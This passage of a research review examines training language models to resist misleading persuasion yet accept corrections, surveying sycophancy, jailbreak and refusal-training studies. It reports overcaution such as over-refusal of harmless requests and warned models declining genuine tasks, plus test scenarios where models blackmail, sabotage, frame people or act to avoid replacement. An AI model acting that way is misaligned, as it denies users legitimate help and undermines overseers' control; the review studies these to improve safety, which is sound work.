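The resist-only training set contained 24,486 pairs from misleading conversations, plus 1,124 that rewarded correct answers before any persuasion. The balanced set added 22,722 pairs from corrective conversations, in which the better replies thanked the user and explained why the new answer was right. For comparison, Tan and colleagues also gave the untrained model an instruction to weigh evidence carefully and accept correct information. The table shows the results after three turns:

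| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.16% | 71.65% | 96.65% | 98.74% |
| Instruction | 81.05% | 87.34% | 94.77% | 98.60% |
| Resist-only | 0.67% | 1.22% | 6.57% | 14.35% |
| Balanced | 13.98% | 70.33% | 73.54% | 89.44% |

After resist-only training, the model almost never wrongly changed its answers on safety questions, but it also rejected nearly every correction. About 12,000 of its training pairs rewarded a refutation over the model's original reply, but training on refutations did not prevent this indiscriminate resistance. The training data included no examples in which refuting the user was a mistake.

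In signal detection terms, an accepted correction is a hit and an abandoned right answer is a false alarm. On knowledge questions, resist-only training made the model far less likely to change its answer but no better at telling when it should, since *d′* was about 0.4 both before and after. Balanced training raised *d′* to about 0.6, and so did the instruction, which involved no training.

On safety questions, *d′* started at −1.0 because the untrained model gave in to misleading messages more readily than to corrective ones. It rose to 0.2 with resist-only training and 1.6 with balanced training. These values are rough because the hits and false alarms come from different questions, and because the trained models got only about 50 of the 472 safety test questions wrong, which left few cases for testing whether they accept corrections.

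### Why balanced training worked better on safety

In the safety set, corrective persuasion always favours the safe option and misleading persuasion always favours an unsafe one, so a model could do well on both by picking the safest-looking option and ignoring the conversation. The scores before persuasion are consistent with this. Balanced training raised initial accuracy on safety questions from 72.03% to 88.98%, but barely changed it on knowledge questions, from 37.38% to 37.54%. Knowledge questions have no such shortcut, and a model that knows little about the subject has no good way to decide whom to believe.

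The refutations may also have addressed the wrong part of the message. Across the seven open models that Tan and colleagues tested without training, simply repeating a wrong answer overturned 76.02% of right answers, while logical appeals overturned 73.41%. If a model gives in to an assertion, explaining the flaw in the accompanying argument won't necessarily help it. But for the two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repetition overturned 32.21% of right answers, and arguments overturned about eight percentage points more.

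The balanced model's replies contain little refutation. In one conversation, the user cites two American government agencies and the American Bar Association to support looking for a fake phone number. The model resists all three times, disagreeing respectfully in almost the same words. Its replies include the objection that a fake number could be deceptive, but they never dispute that these bodies gave such advice.

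These results don't show how much the refutations contributed. The answer pairs trained the model directly on the kind of single-letter reply that the test scored, and Tan and colleagues didn't train a version without the refutation pairs.

The amount of training also mattered. With a fifth of the data, the resist-only model abandoned 13.64% of right answers on safety and accepted 64.76% of corrections, close to the fully trained balanced model. On knowledge questions it did slightly better than that model on both measures, at 72.14% and 92.25%. With two-fifths of the data, its acceptance of safety corrections fell to 10.39%. Stopping resist-only training early could therefore provide much of the benefit of balanced training, but engineers would need corrective examples in their tests to know when to stop.

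### Rewarding replies for where they lead

Persuasion-balanced training doesn't use prewritten refutations. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and used the outcome of each debate to decide which replies to reward.

Both models first answered the question separately, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. They then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader wrote one message based on logic, one on emotion and one on credibility, and the listener wrote one accepting reply and one resistant one. Each reply started a new branch in a tree of possible debates, and each branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

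A reply *y* earns one point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it, which make up the set *C*(*y*):

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in C(y)} s(y')$$

Suppose one model has said "yes" to brushing and the other has raised the enamel argument. The reply "I disagree, brush after every meal" earns one point, and if it leads to two more correct replies, its score is 3. A concession earns no point, but it scores 1 if a single later reply returns to the right answer. The disagreement therefore becomes the preferred reply in a preference pair. When a model starts out wrong, the same rule favours conceding. The model doesn't have to give a reason for disagreeing, since a bare "I disagree" can be the preferred reply.

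Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fine-tuned models on the better replies and then applied DPO to the pairs, with equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting. They also trained resist-only and accept-only versions. The table gives averages over three training runs of Llama 3.1 70B. "Misinformation adopted" comes from a separate test in which an adversary argues logically for false answers:

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted |
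|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training looks best when models are tested on misinformation alone, although its lead over balanced training is smaller than its own variation between runs (a standard deviation of 13.6 points). It does worse than no training when the test also includes corrections. Some resist-only runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all, which helps explain why they kept fewer right answers than the untrained model.

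Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a similar effect when they simply asked the models whether they were sure. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model hardly changed its answers, but its accuracy was only about 44% before the question. The balanced model's accuracy stayed at about 73%.

One published debate is about who scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final besides Geoff Hurst. The other model correctly answers Martin Peters and gives the minute of his goal. The resist-only model replies that the goal was an own goal by Helmut Haller, who in fact scored for West Germany. It had learned to produce text that reads like a refutation, and it did so here against a true claim.

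Resist-only training thus made models stubborn whether the rewarded replies were refutations by GPT-4o-mini or moves from the models' own debates. Corrective examples largely prevented this. Refutations could still improve balanced training, but showing that would require comparing models trained on refutations with otherwise identical models trained on refusals. Such a comparison would be closer to the studies that compared rationales with refusals.

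### What the balanced model goes by

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what makes a trained model change its answer. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes/no outcomes, to the decisions of a balanced Llama 3.1 8B. The predictors included how confident each side sounded, how uncertain the untrained model was and whether the proposed answer was correct.

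Only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were statistically significant predictors of its decisions. Together they predicted those decisions with 95.91% accuracy, compared with 96.36% for all the predictors. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that the model adopts whichever answer it finds more likely. This conclusion would be less informative if they measured the probabilities after showing the model the argument, because the probabilities would already include the argument's effect.

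If they are right, the model can reject the enamel argument without finding a flaw in it, because "yes" is still the more likely answer. This is sensible when the model knows the subject well, but it offers less protection when the model knows little, and a liar who made the false answer seem likely enough would still persuade it. Relying on likelihood may also explain why Tan and colleagues' balanced model did poorly on knowledge questions, most of which it got wrong from the start.

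The policy is useful when models work together. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama 70B with the weaker 8B model and found that when the 70B model answered first, the 8B model often persuaded it to abandon correct answers. Balanced training of the larger model raised the pair's average accuracy only from 71.7% to 74.2%, but it removed most of the effect of speaking order.

### Separating evidence from pressure

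In a trivia debate, a model might change its answer because the user may know something or only because the user insists. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) separates these reasons with puzzles in which a model infers a hidden fact from clues of known strength. The user then disagrees, and the prompt states how reliable the user is. The model should multiply the odds of the user's answer by nine if the user is right nine times in ten, and leave them unchanged if the user is right half the time.

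Pressure without evidence changed 77% of an untrained Qwen 7B model's answers. After training only on examples of resisting pressure, the model also resisted pressure in wordings it hadn't seen, but it updated on real evidence only about 1% of the time. Before training, it had followed reversed evidence 98% of the time. The trained model would have appeared to generalise successfully on a test that used only new wordings of pressure. Fine-tuning taught the model both to resist pressure and to update on evidence only when the training examples covered both.

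Short replies may exaggerate the conflict between resisting pushback and accepting correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that in models of up to eight billion weights, the two were closely linked when replies were too short for the models to finish reasoning. When replies could be longer, the two were no longer closely linked, and in most settings pushback led to more corrections than capitulations. This could affect Tan and colleagues' results because they scored single letters, although their model had already written a reply to the user. But *Room to Reconsider* used a challenge that contained no information, so longer replies may help less against a developed argument.

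### Published fact-checks

Models may already get something like a refutational defence from ordinary training data. Published fact-checks are often laid out much like McGuire's defensive passages, with the refutation taking up most of the text.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* audited four leading models, collecting 2,268 responses to 63 fabrications spread by eight known influence operations. The models rejected 81% of the fabrications, repeated disinformation in 3% of cases and otherwise left it unclear whether the claim was true. They rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the rest. These averages imply that fact-checkers had debunked only about 20 of the 63.

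General suspicion can't explain the 17-point gap, because the same models answered both groups of questions. But the fabrications in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fact-checkers tend to choose widespread claims that they can disprove, and such claims also attract news coverage. The models might have learned from that coverage, or the claims might have been easier to reject even without it.

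The audit's exploratory analysis supports training data as the explanation. Models repeated the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections had been available during their training periods. This evidence is suggestive, but journalists covering the same fabrication may use the same vocabulary.

Live search could produce a similar gap, since a model that finds a fact-check while answering doesn't need to have learned it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that researchers gave models each claim with relevant summaries of fact-checks by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The best setup's score, averaged over the possible verdicts, rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models with web search alone scored well below 0.90, so search doesn't guarantee that a model finds the right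 page.

The evidence favors training data as the explanation for the audit's result but doesn't settle the matter. Researchers could test it by turning search off and comparing a model's responses to fabrications debunked shortly before its training data ends with its responses to similar ones debunked shortly after. Even a clear result would show protection only against claims already refuted, which is the refutational-same case in McGuire's terms.

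## Whether models learn reasons or only when to refuse

A model can learn to write refutations without learning when a refutation is correct. For example, one of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only models refuted a correct answer about the 1966 World Cup final. To find out whether training can teach models more than this, researchers need a definition of "reason" that they can test by observing a model's behaviour.

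### Three tests

A transferable reason is a learned ground for resisting that extends to new arguments with the same flaw and lapses when somebody removes the flaw. If the model also writes its reason down, the written reason should affect its decision. Researchers could test a model trained on the enamel refutation in three ways:

| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| New argument | "Hard brushing damages the gums, so don't brush after meals." | The model resists |
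| Repair | "Acid softens enamel for a while, so wait half an hour before you brush." | The model agrees |
| Changed reason | An engineer edits the model's reasoning to say that this user produces almost no saliva | The model becomes less likely to say "yes, brush after every meal" |

Like the enamel argument, the gum argument is flawed because it counts only against one way of brushing. It doesn't mention enamel, so a model that had only learned to answer "enamel" with "saliva" couldn't refute it. The repaired argument's conclusion follows, but a model that refuses by matching patterns would still reject it because it uses nearly the same words as the original attack.

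For the changed-reason test, let *x* be the question with the argument, *r* the model's refutation, *r*′ the edited refutation and *v* the verdict "yes". The test measures how much the edit changes the probability of the verdict:

$$\Delta = p_\theta(v \mid x, r) - p_\theta(v \mid x, r')$$

If Δ is close to zero, the model would have said "yes" whichever reasons it had written. The reasons must come before the verdict to affect it. Resist-only training doesn't prepare a model for this test, because every training reply reaches the same verdict.

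The balanced models from Tan and colleagues and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did better than resist-only models on tests similar to the repair test. However, the corrections the balanced models accepted were not repaired versions of the misleading arguments.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A cleaner comparison of reasons with refusals comes from safety training, which uses harmful requests instead of arguments. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split replies to harmful requests into a refusal, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned copies of four base models on the refusals, the rationales or both, using 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones for each copy.

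They then tested the models on jailbreaks and on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "shoot" a good photo. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training reply | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 46% | 25% |
| Refusal, then rationale | 40% | 21% |
| Rationale only | 65% | 20% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 75% | not reported |

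Rationales had little effect on how often the model refused jailbreaks but greatly reduced how often it refused harmless requests, so they mainly helped it tell the two apart. If refusing a jailbreak counts as a hit and refusing a harmless request as a false alarm, *d′* is about 0.6 for both kinds of training that include a refusal and 1.2 for rationales alone. These values are rough because the harmful and harmless requests come from different collections. After each kind of training, the model complied with at most 6% of plain harmful requests.

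Training a model to give a rationale after a refusal didn't stop it from refusing harmless requests. It learned to produce a reason that fit the refusal. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it declined and then advised caution when handling balloons.

Length doesn't explain the advantage of training on rationales. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal, and models trained on these still answered many more harmless requests than models trained on refusals.

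The fixed wording of refusals explains part of it. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 65% to 45%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. The share was 55% when the rationale followed a real refusal written in 15 different ways. Once a model has memorized a fixed opening, it mostly has to learn when to use it, and alarming words are an easy cue.

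Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal only to training replies about requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for questions about drugs stayed at 80%. The effect was not always limited to the chosen word, since the model answered fewer questions containing "money" whichever word they chose.

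The harmless requests come close to the repair test because they keep the alarming words and remove the harm, but they are still easier than a repaired argument. A model can distinguish a balloon from a house by one noun, but it has to connect the conclusion to the evidence to determine that "wait half an hour" follows and "don't brush" doesn't.

Training on longer reasoning doesn't guarantee the same gain. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested six methods that train models to reason about safety before they answer. With one method, a Qwen model complied with 30.9% of harmful requests, down from 86.9%, but its false refusals rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Its *d′* rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6, so most of the change came from refusing more often overall. Across the six methods and four models tested, Ri and colleagues found no consistent improvement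 on both kinds of error.

### Attacks unlike those in training

Refusal training often fails when an attack looks different from the training examples. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. The trained model gave harmful replies to 3.5% of plain harmful requests, but to 92% of requests that used persuasion techniques.

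To see whether the model could refuse these attacks, they sampled up to 128 replies to each one. When they counted only the best reply, attack success fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that refusal training had failed to bring it out.

Sampling that many replies makes the test easy to pass, though. A model that refused at random one time in a hundred would refuse at least once in 128 tries about 72% of the time. The result shows only that the model could produce a refusal, which doesn't establish that it had recognised the harm.

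Their second piece of evidence comes from the model's activations. They use an informal version of a standard bound on how a model performs on unfamiliar data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here ε is the rate of harmful replies, *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of the training attacks and of new attacks, and λ is error that training can't remove. A model can refuse every training example and still fail on new attacks if *d* is large. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed their own group, but the unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with helpful requests.

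Wang and colleagues therefore trained models to reason through each request before answering. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, following guidelines that told it to work in steps, reflect on its progress and score its steps for safety. The researchers removed the guidelines from the prompts before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without instructions. With this training, the persuasive requests succeeded 44% of the time instead of 92% on the 8B model, and 38% instead of 72% on a 70B model. With only 800 harmful requests in training, the reduction on the 8B model was much smaller, from 84% to 72%.

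This is the closest result here to a defence against persuasion, and it shows that training on reasons can help with attacks absent from training. It doesn't show that training on reasons works best. In a separate comparison on a Llama 3 model that its makers had already trained for safety, the method lowered the success rate of persuasive attacks only from 32% to 26%, while latent adversarial training, which uses no written reasons, lowered it to 2%.

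In Liu and colleagues' tests, though, latent adversarial training made models refuse many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues' main tests of helpfulness cover maths, coding and tool use, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning avoids this problem.

### Reasons for resisting temptation

Anthropic has reported larger gains from training on reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average.

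They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as one to weigh its role carefully and act openly within society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The AI again behaved well in every example, but its replies contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3%.

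In a third set of examples, Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI itself faced no such temptation. In one conversation, a security expert for a power grid asked how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude declined to choose a figure, explained why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggested ways to speed up approval. Training on three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check for misaligned behaviour.

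The model learned to advise users and then behaved better as an agent, so the training generalized widely, but the cause is harder to identify. In a final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the trained model's rate of misaligned acts was 19%, almost as high as with no training. The rewrite may have improved the reasons in the advice, but it could also have improved the judgement, tone and relevance of the whole reply.

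The original demonstrations also included some reasons. In one, the AI refused to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. Kutasov and colleagues were therefore comparing less reasoning with more, and the replies with more reasoning probably differed in other ways too.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of written reasons from that of better answers, in an experiment with inoculation prompting. One DeepSeek model was trained on replies that included reasoning, and another was trained on the same final answers with the reasoning removed. When the test included the inoculation prompt, misalignment was 3.1% with the full text and 6.3% with the answers alone, compared with 18.4% in a baseline trained on data without reasoning. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore appeared without written reasoning in the training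 data. If Kutasov and colleagues' result divides similarly, most of it would come from better replies and less from the reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested temptation rather than persuasion. In their scenarios, the model has a goal and discovers an opportunity for blackmail, but nobody argues that blackmail is justified. A model that resists this temptation may still give in to a user with a clever argument. The blackmail scenarios also have no counterpart in which a similar-looking act, such as reporting a colleague's real misconduct, would be right.

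### Same examples, different explanations

If models learn from reasons, changing the reason should change what they learn from the same examples. To test this, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining why the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, for example cream cheese to Brie. In one copy's documents, the explanation was that the assistant valued affordable things, and in the other's, that it valued American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed these preferences.

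The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese chats were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the same values less strongly.

This applies the changed-reason test to the training data instead of to a single reply, and the models pass. But the documents stated each value openly, so the models could have learned a general preference for cheap or American things, which the chats then strengthened, without using the value as a reason for choosing cream cheese.

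Li and colleagues also tried the method on scenarios like Anthropic's. They first trained models on documents that discussed a "model spec", which sets out how a model should behave, and explained why a model shouldn't act unethically to avoid being replaced. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. Together, the two stages cut the rate of misaligned acts from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

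Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misaligned acts. Explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In one model, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the other, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%. This matters for persuasion because a persuader may try to talk a model into reinterpreting its rules this way.

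The evidence on whether such effects last is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents from an earlier study made a model less aligned on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents were aligned or misaligned. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning. The two studies used different documents, models and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

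### Whether written reasons drive the decision

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so researchers can check whether that text affects the decision to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 requests that ranged from borderline to clearly harmful. For each request, they generated five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain were much more consistent than replies from different chains, so the text of the chain affects whether the model refuses.

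The chain of thought doesn't always affect the outcome through the reasons it contains. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests where the outcome depended on the chain. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the chain's first sentence often determined whether the model complied. When a request for instructions on identity theft led to a chain that opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model almost always complied, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1. When the chain opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused every time.

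Neither sentence contains a reason for or against helping. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because both models had copied its habits. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, settled on an outcome more gradually.

A changed-reason test therefore needs a control in which the engineer rewords the reason without changing its meaning. Δ should be large when the meaning changes and small when only the wording does. The identity theft example suggests that some models would fail the control, even if their decisions seemed to depend on what they wrote.

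Ri and colleagues give stronger grounds for doubt. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76–88% (guessing would give 50%). This alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the decision. If a request is obviously harmful, good reasoning will always lead to a refusal, so the result is predictable in advance.

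Their next experiment leaves less room for other explanations. They had other models label each sentence of a chain as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and found that 15–34% of chains switched between refusal and compliance. They then generated 100 replies from the text before each switch and 100 from the text after it. Depending on the model, 71–92% of the switches had no significant effect on the outcome, so in many chains the outcome was already settled when the model appeared to be weighing both options.

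Of the remaining changes that had a significant effect, 87–98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied, which is more encouraging. Written reasons only occasionally drive decisions in these models. These were open models of moderate size, and the largest current models may differ.

Wang and colleagues saw the same gap in an early version of their method. When asked to help plan a violent protest, the model gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and then supplied the plan. To fix this, they trained the model to refer to the score before answering, which cut the success rate of one family of jailbreaks from 11% to 4.5%. They didn't test whether editing the score would change the answer.

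The researchers tested a new consideration by adding a guideline about role-play to the prompt, against an attack that often relies on invented roles. Attack success on the reasoning-trained 8B model fell from 68% to 14%, while the refusal-trained model failed 96% of the time with or without the guideline. Reasoning training seems to have made the model better at using a consideration it hadn't trained on. But this guideline favoured refusal, and a guideline that favoured helping would be a better test.

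Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a test in that direction on models that check messages against a list of rules. They took messages that broke one rule and deleted that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". A small Qwen model answered "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for this task, did so only 36% of the time. Reasoning helped here, perhaps because the rules were in the prompt and the model could look them up, which it can't do in the same way with a reason learned in training.

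Models can also be wrong about their own rules. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model how it handled various kinds of request, then had another model write requests that the Llama model should refuse according to its answers. It refused 36% of them. After training to make its explanations match its behaviour, the figure rose to 92%. That makes the explanations much more useful for predicting what the model will do, but an explanation can describe a decision accurately without having caused it.

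Pres and colleagues also trained in the opposite direction, rewarding replies that followed the model's stated rules. Harmful replies on the HarmBench test fell from 15% to 0.5%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1% to 10%. Here too it's unclear whether the rules mattered, because a model rewarded by a judge that never saw the stated rules matched its own explanations slightly better than the model trained to follow the rules.

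### Could a richer pattern explain the results?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these findings and still deny that any model has learned a reason. A model has to use more details of the request to write a rationale about counterfeiting than to write "I'm sorry", so training on such rationales may only teach it a more detailed pattern of when to refuse. The model would then distinguish more cases correctly and write better explanations, but the explanations would have no connection to how it distinguishes the cases.

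That may well be true of Kim and Kim's models. But the definition of a transferable reason depends only on behaviour, and a pattern fine enough to pass all three tests on new subjects would count as one. The sceptic's claim is therefore a prediction that models will fail somewhere, and so far the tests have been too scattered to check it:

| Study | New cases | Repair | Changed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
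| Kim and Kim | Partial pass | Partial pass | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Partial pass | Not tested | Early version failed in one example |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Pass | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | Pass | Not tested | Pass, for reasons given in training |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed: wording matters too |
| Ri and colleagues | Not tested | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
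| *LPG* | Not tested | Partial pass | Partial pass, for rules in the prompt |
| Pres and colleagues | Pass | Slightly worse after training | Not tested |

None of these studies gave one model all three tests, and none used developed arguments against a correct belief. The most direct experiment would train one copy of a model on refutations and another on refusals, then show both copies pairs of arguments on new subjects. Each pair would contain a flawed argument and its repaired version, worded as similarly as possible, and a copy would get the pair right only if it resisted the flawed argument and accepted the repaired one. A copy that resisted 90% of all arguments regardless of merit would score 90% on the flawed arguments alone but would get only about 9% of the pairs right.

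## Whether warnings do for a model what threat does for people

In inoculation theory, a warning is supposed to help by producing threat. Forewarning can prompt people to counterargue, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), although the pooled human studies found no link between greater threat and greater resistance. A warning could also help a model more simply, as an instruction to be careful.

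### Where a model might have something like threat

| Possible counterpart | Toothbrushing example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | "Someone may try to talk you out of this." | The reply, as long as the warning is there |
| Warning in the training examples | The same sentence above every training prompt | The weights, by changing what the model learns from each example |
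| Loss or reward | A high loss on "yes" after the enamel attack | The weights |

The loss is arguably the counterpart of threat, because it drives change, and more change where the model is more vulnerable. But the weights change without the model receiving any information that its answer was at risk, because the software calculates the loss after the model has produced its probabilities and never adds it to the text the model processes.

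The loss is also high for any improbable word, such as "saliva" in a refutation, even when the model already resists the attack being refuted. A student who feels threatened is supposed to look for arguments that nobody gave him, but the gradient only makes the engineer's chosen reply more likely. A reward in reinforcement learning is a slightly better match for threat because the model writes its own replies, but the reward also comes after the reply is finished.

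Putting the warning in the training examples lets the model read it, but may weaken the training. Suppose the warning raises the probability of "yes" after the enamel attack from 0.10 to 0.60. The push on "yes" then falls from 0.90 to 0.40, so the model learns less from the same attack. Inoculation prompting relies on this effect to keep a model from learning bad habits, but the effect could also keep a model from learning a good one. The model might also learn to resist only when warned. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning could have had this problem, since every training prompt contained an instruction to hold firm.

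### What a motivated defence would look like

A model could resist persuasion more after a warning just because it obeys the warning, so more resistance alone doesn't show anything like threat. Better evidence would be that a warning containing no instructions leads the model to write more or better counterarguments, and that these counterarguments increase its resistance.

Researchers could test this on a model that reasons before it answers. Let *x* be the question with the attack, *v* the correct verdict, $g_w$ the reasoning the model writes after a warning and $g_0$ the reasoning it writes without one. The researchers would delete the warning, along with any mention of it in the reasoning, and calculate:

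$$\Delta_g = \mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(v \mid x, g_w)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(v \mid x, g_0)\big]$$

If Δ<sub>g</sub> is about as large as the warning's whole effect, the warning worked by changing the reasoning. If Δ<sub>g</sub> is close to zero, the warning changed the answer directly, as an instruction would. A repaired version of the argument should still persuade the warned model, since otherwise the model may only be refusing at greater length.

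*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that models whose reasoning can be switched on or off resist persuasion much better with it on. This offers some support for the idea that reasoning can protect a model, but it doesn't show that a warning makes a model reason more.

### Warnings in the prompt

Warnings don't help every model. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, took questions that models could answer correctly and added text supporting a wrong answer. A simple warning about misinformation in the system prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini less likely to adopt the wrong answer. The warning made no significant difference to four open models with seven or eight billion weights. One was a version of Mistral 7B, a model that had gained a lot from Huang and colleagues' instruction to hold firm. The tests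 were different, but an explicit instruction may work on models that a warning doesn't help.

Kanaan and colleagues come closest to testing a warning and an inoculation side by side. They gave five models 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each paired with a genuine notice. Of the false notices, 79 were meant to obtain a payment or login details, and 117 gave false information about logistics (schedules, locations or procedures). The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools that could submit a form, send a payment, message people or add a calendar event. The model failed if it issued a complete command containing the harmful details.

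The forewarning was 44 words long. It described urgent deadlines, account checks and fees as common vehicles for fraud, and said that the model might see such a message. The two inoculating messages were about 200 words long and combined a warning with misleading examples and refutations. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used examples that told the reader to do something, as the attacks did. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action:

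| Model | No defence | Unrelated text | Forewarning | Refuted reports | Refuted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% |

Compared with unrelated text, the forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. Neither inoculating message worked better than the forewarning on any model, and on Llama both did significantly worse.

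A smaller, earlier study by the same researchers was more favourable to refuted examples. It used 20 notices that the researchers had written, and one message added a labelled example of manipulation to the warning. Gemma 2 27B carried out the harmful action 77% of the time with no defence, 44% with the warning and 23% with the example added. But the example made no difference on Gemma 2 9B, and Llama did worse with it, carrying out the harmful action 32% of the time compared with 20% with the warning alone.

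The main result does not show that threat matters more than refutation in models, for two reasons. First, the forewarning ended by telling the model to verify such claims through an official channel before acting, so it partly instructed the model to do what the test scored. Second, Kanaan and colleagues did not test a message that had refutations but no warning. Their results show that these refuted examples added nothing to a warning, but not what refutations would have done alone. McGuire made a different comparison and found that a warning added nothing measurable to a refutation.

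### Better judgement or less action

The forewarning also made most of the models complete fewer legitimate tasks. Gemini's completion rate fell from 89% without a defence to 48% with the forewarning, and Llama's fell from 96% to 78%. The rates for the two Gemma models fell by 2 and 7 percentage points, and Qwen, which the warning hardly affected, showed no drop.

In signal detection terms, declining a false notice is a hit and declining a genuine one is a false alarm. The forewarning raised Gemini's hits from 71% to 93% but its false alarms from 11% to 52%, so *d′*, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of notice apart, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. Llama's fell from about 1.1 to 0.7. By this measure, the warned models were no better at choosing when to act, and they acted less often on both false and genuine notices. The scoring is a little harsh, because the forewarning asked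 models to verify requests, and declining a genuine request in order to verify it counts as a false alarm.

The credibility ratings look more favourable. On the same notices, the forewarning and both inoculating messages made all five models better at rating genuine notices above false ones. Qwen improved too, though it still carried out nearly every harmful request.

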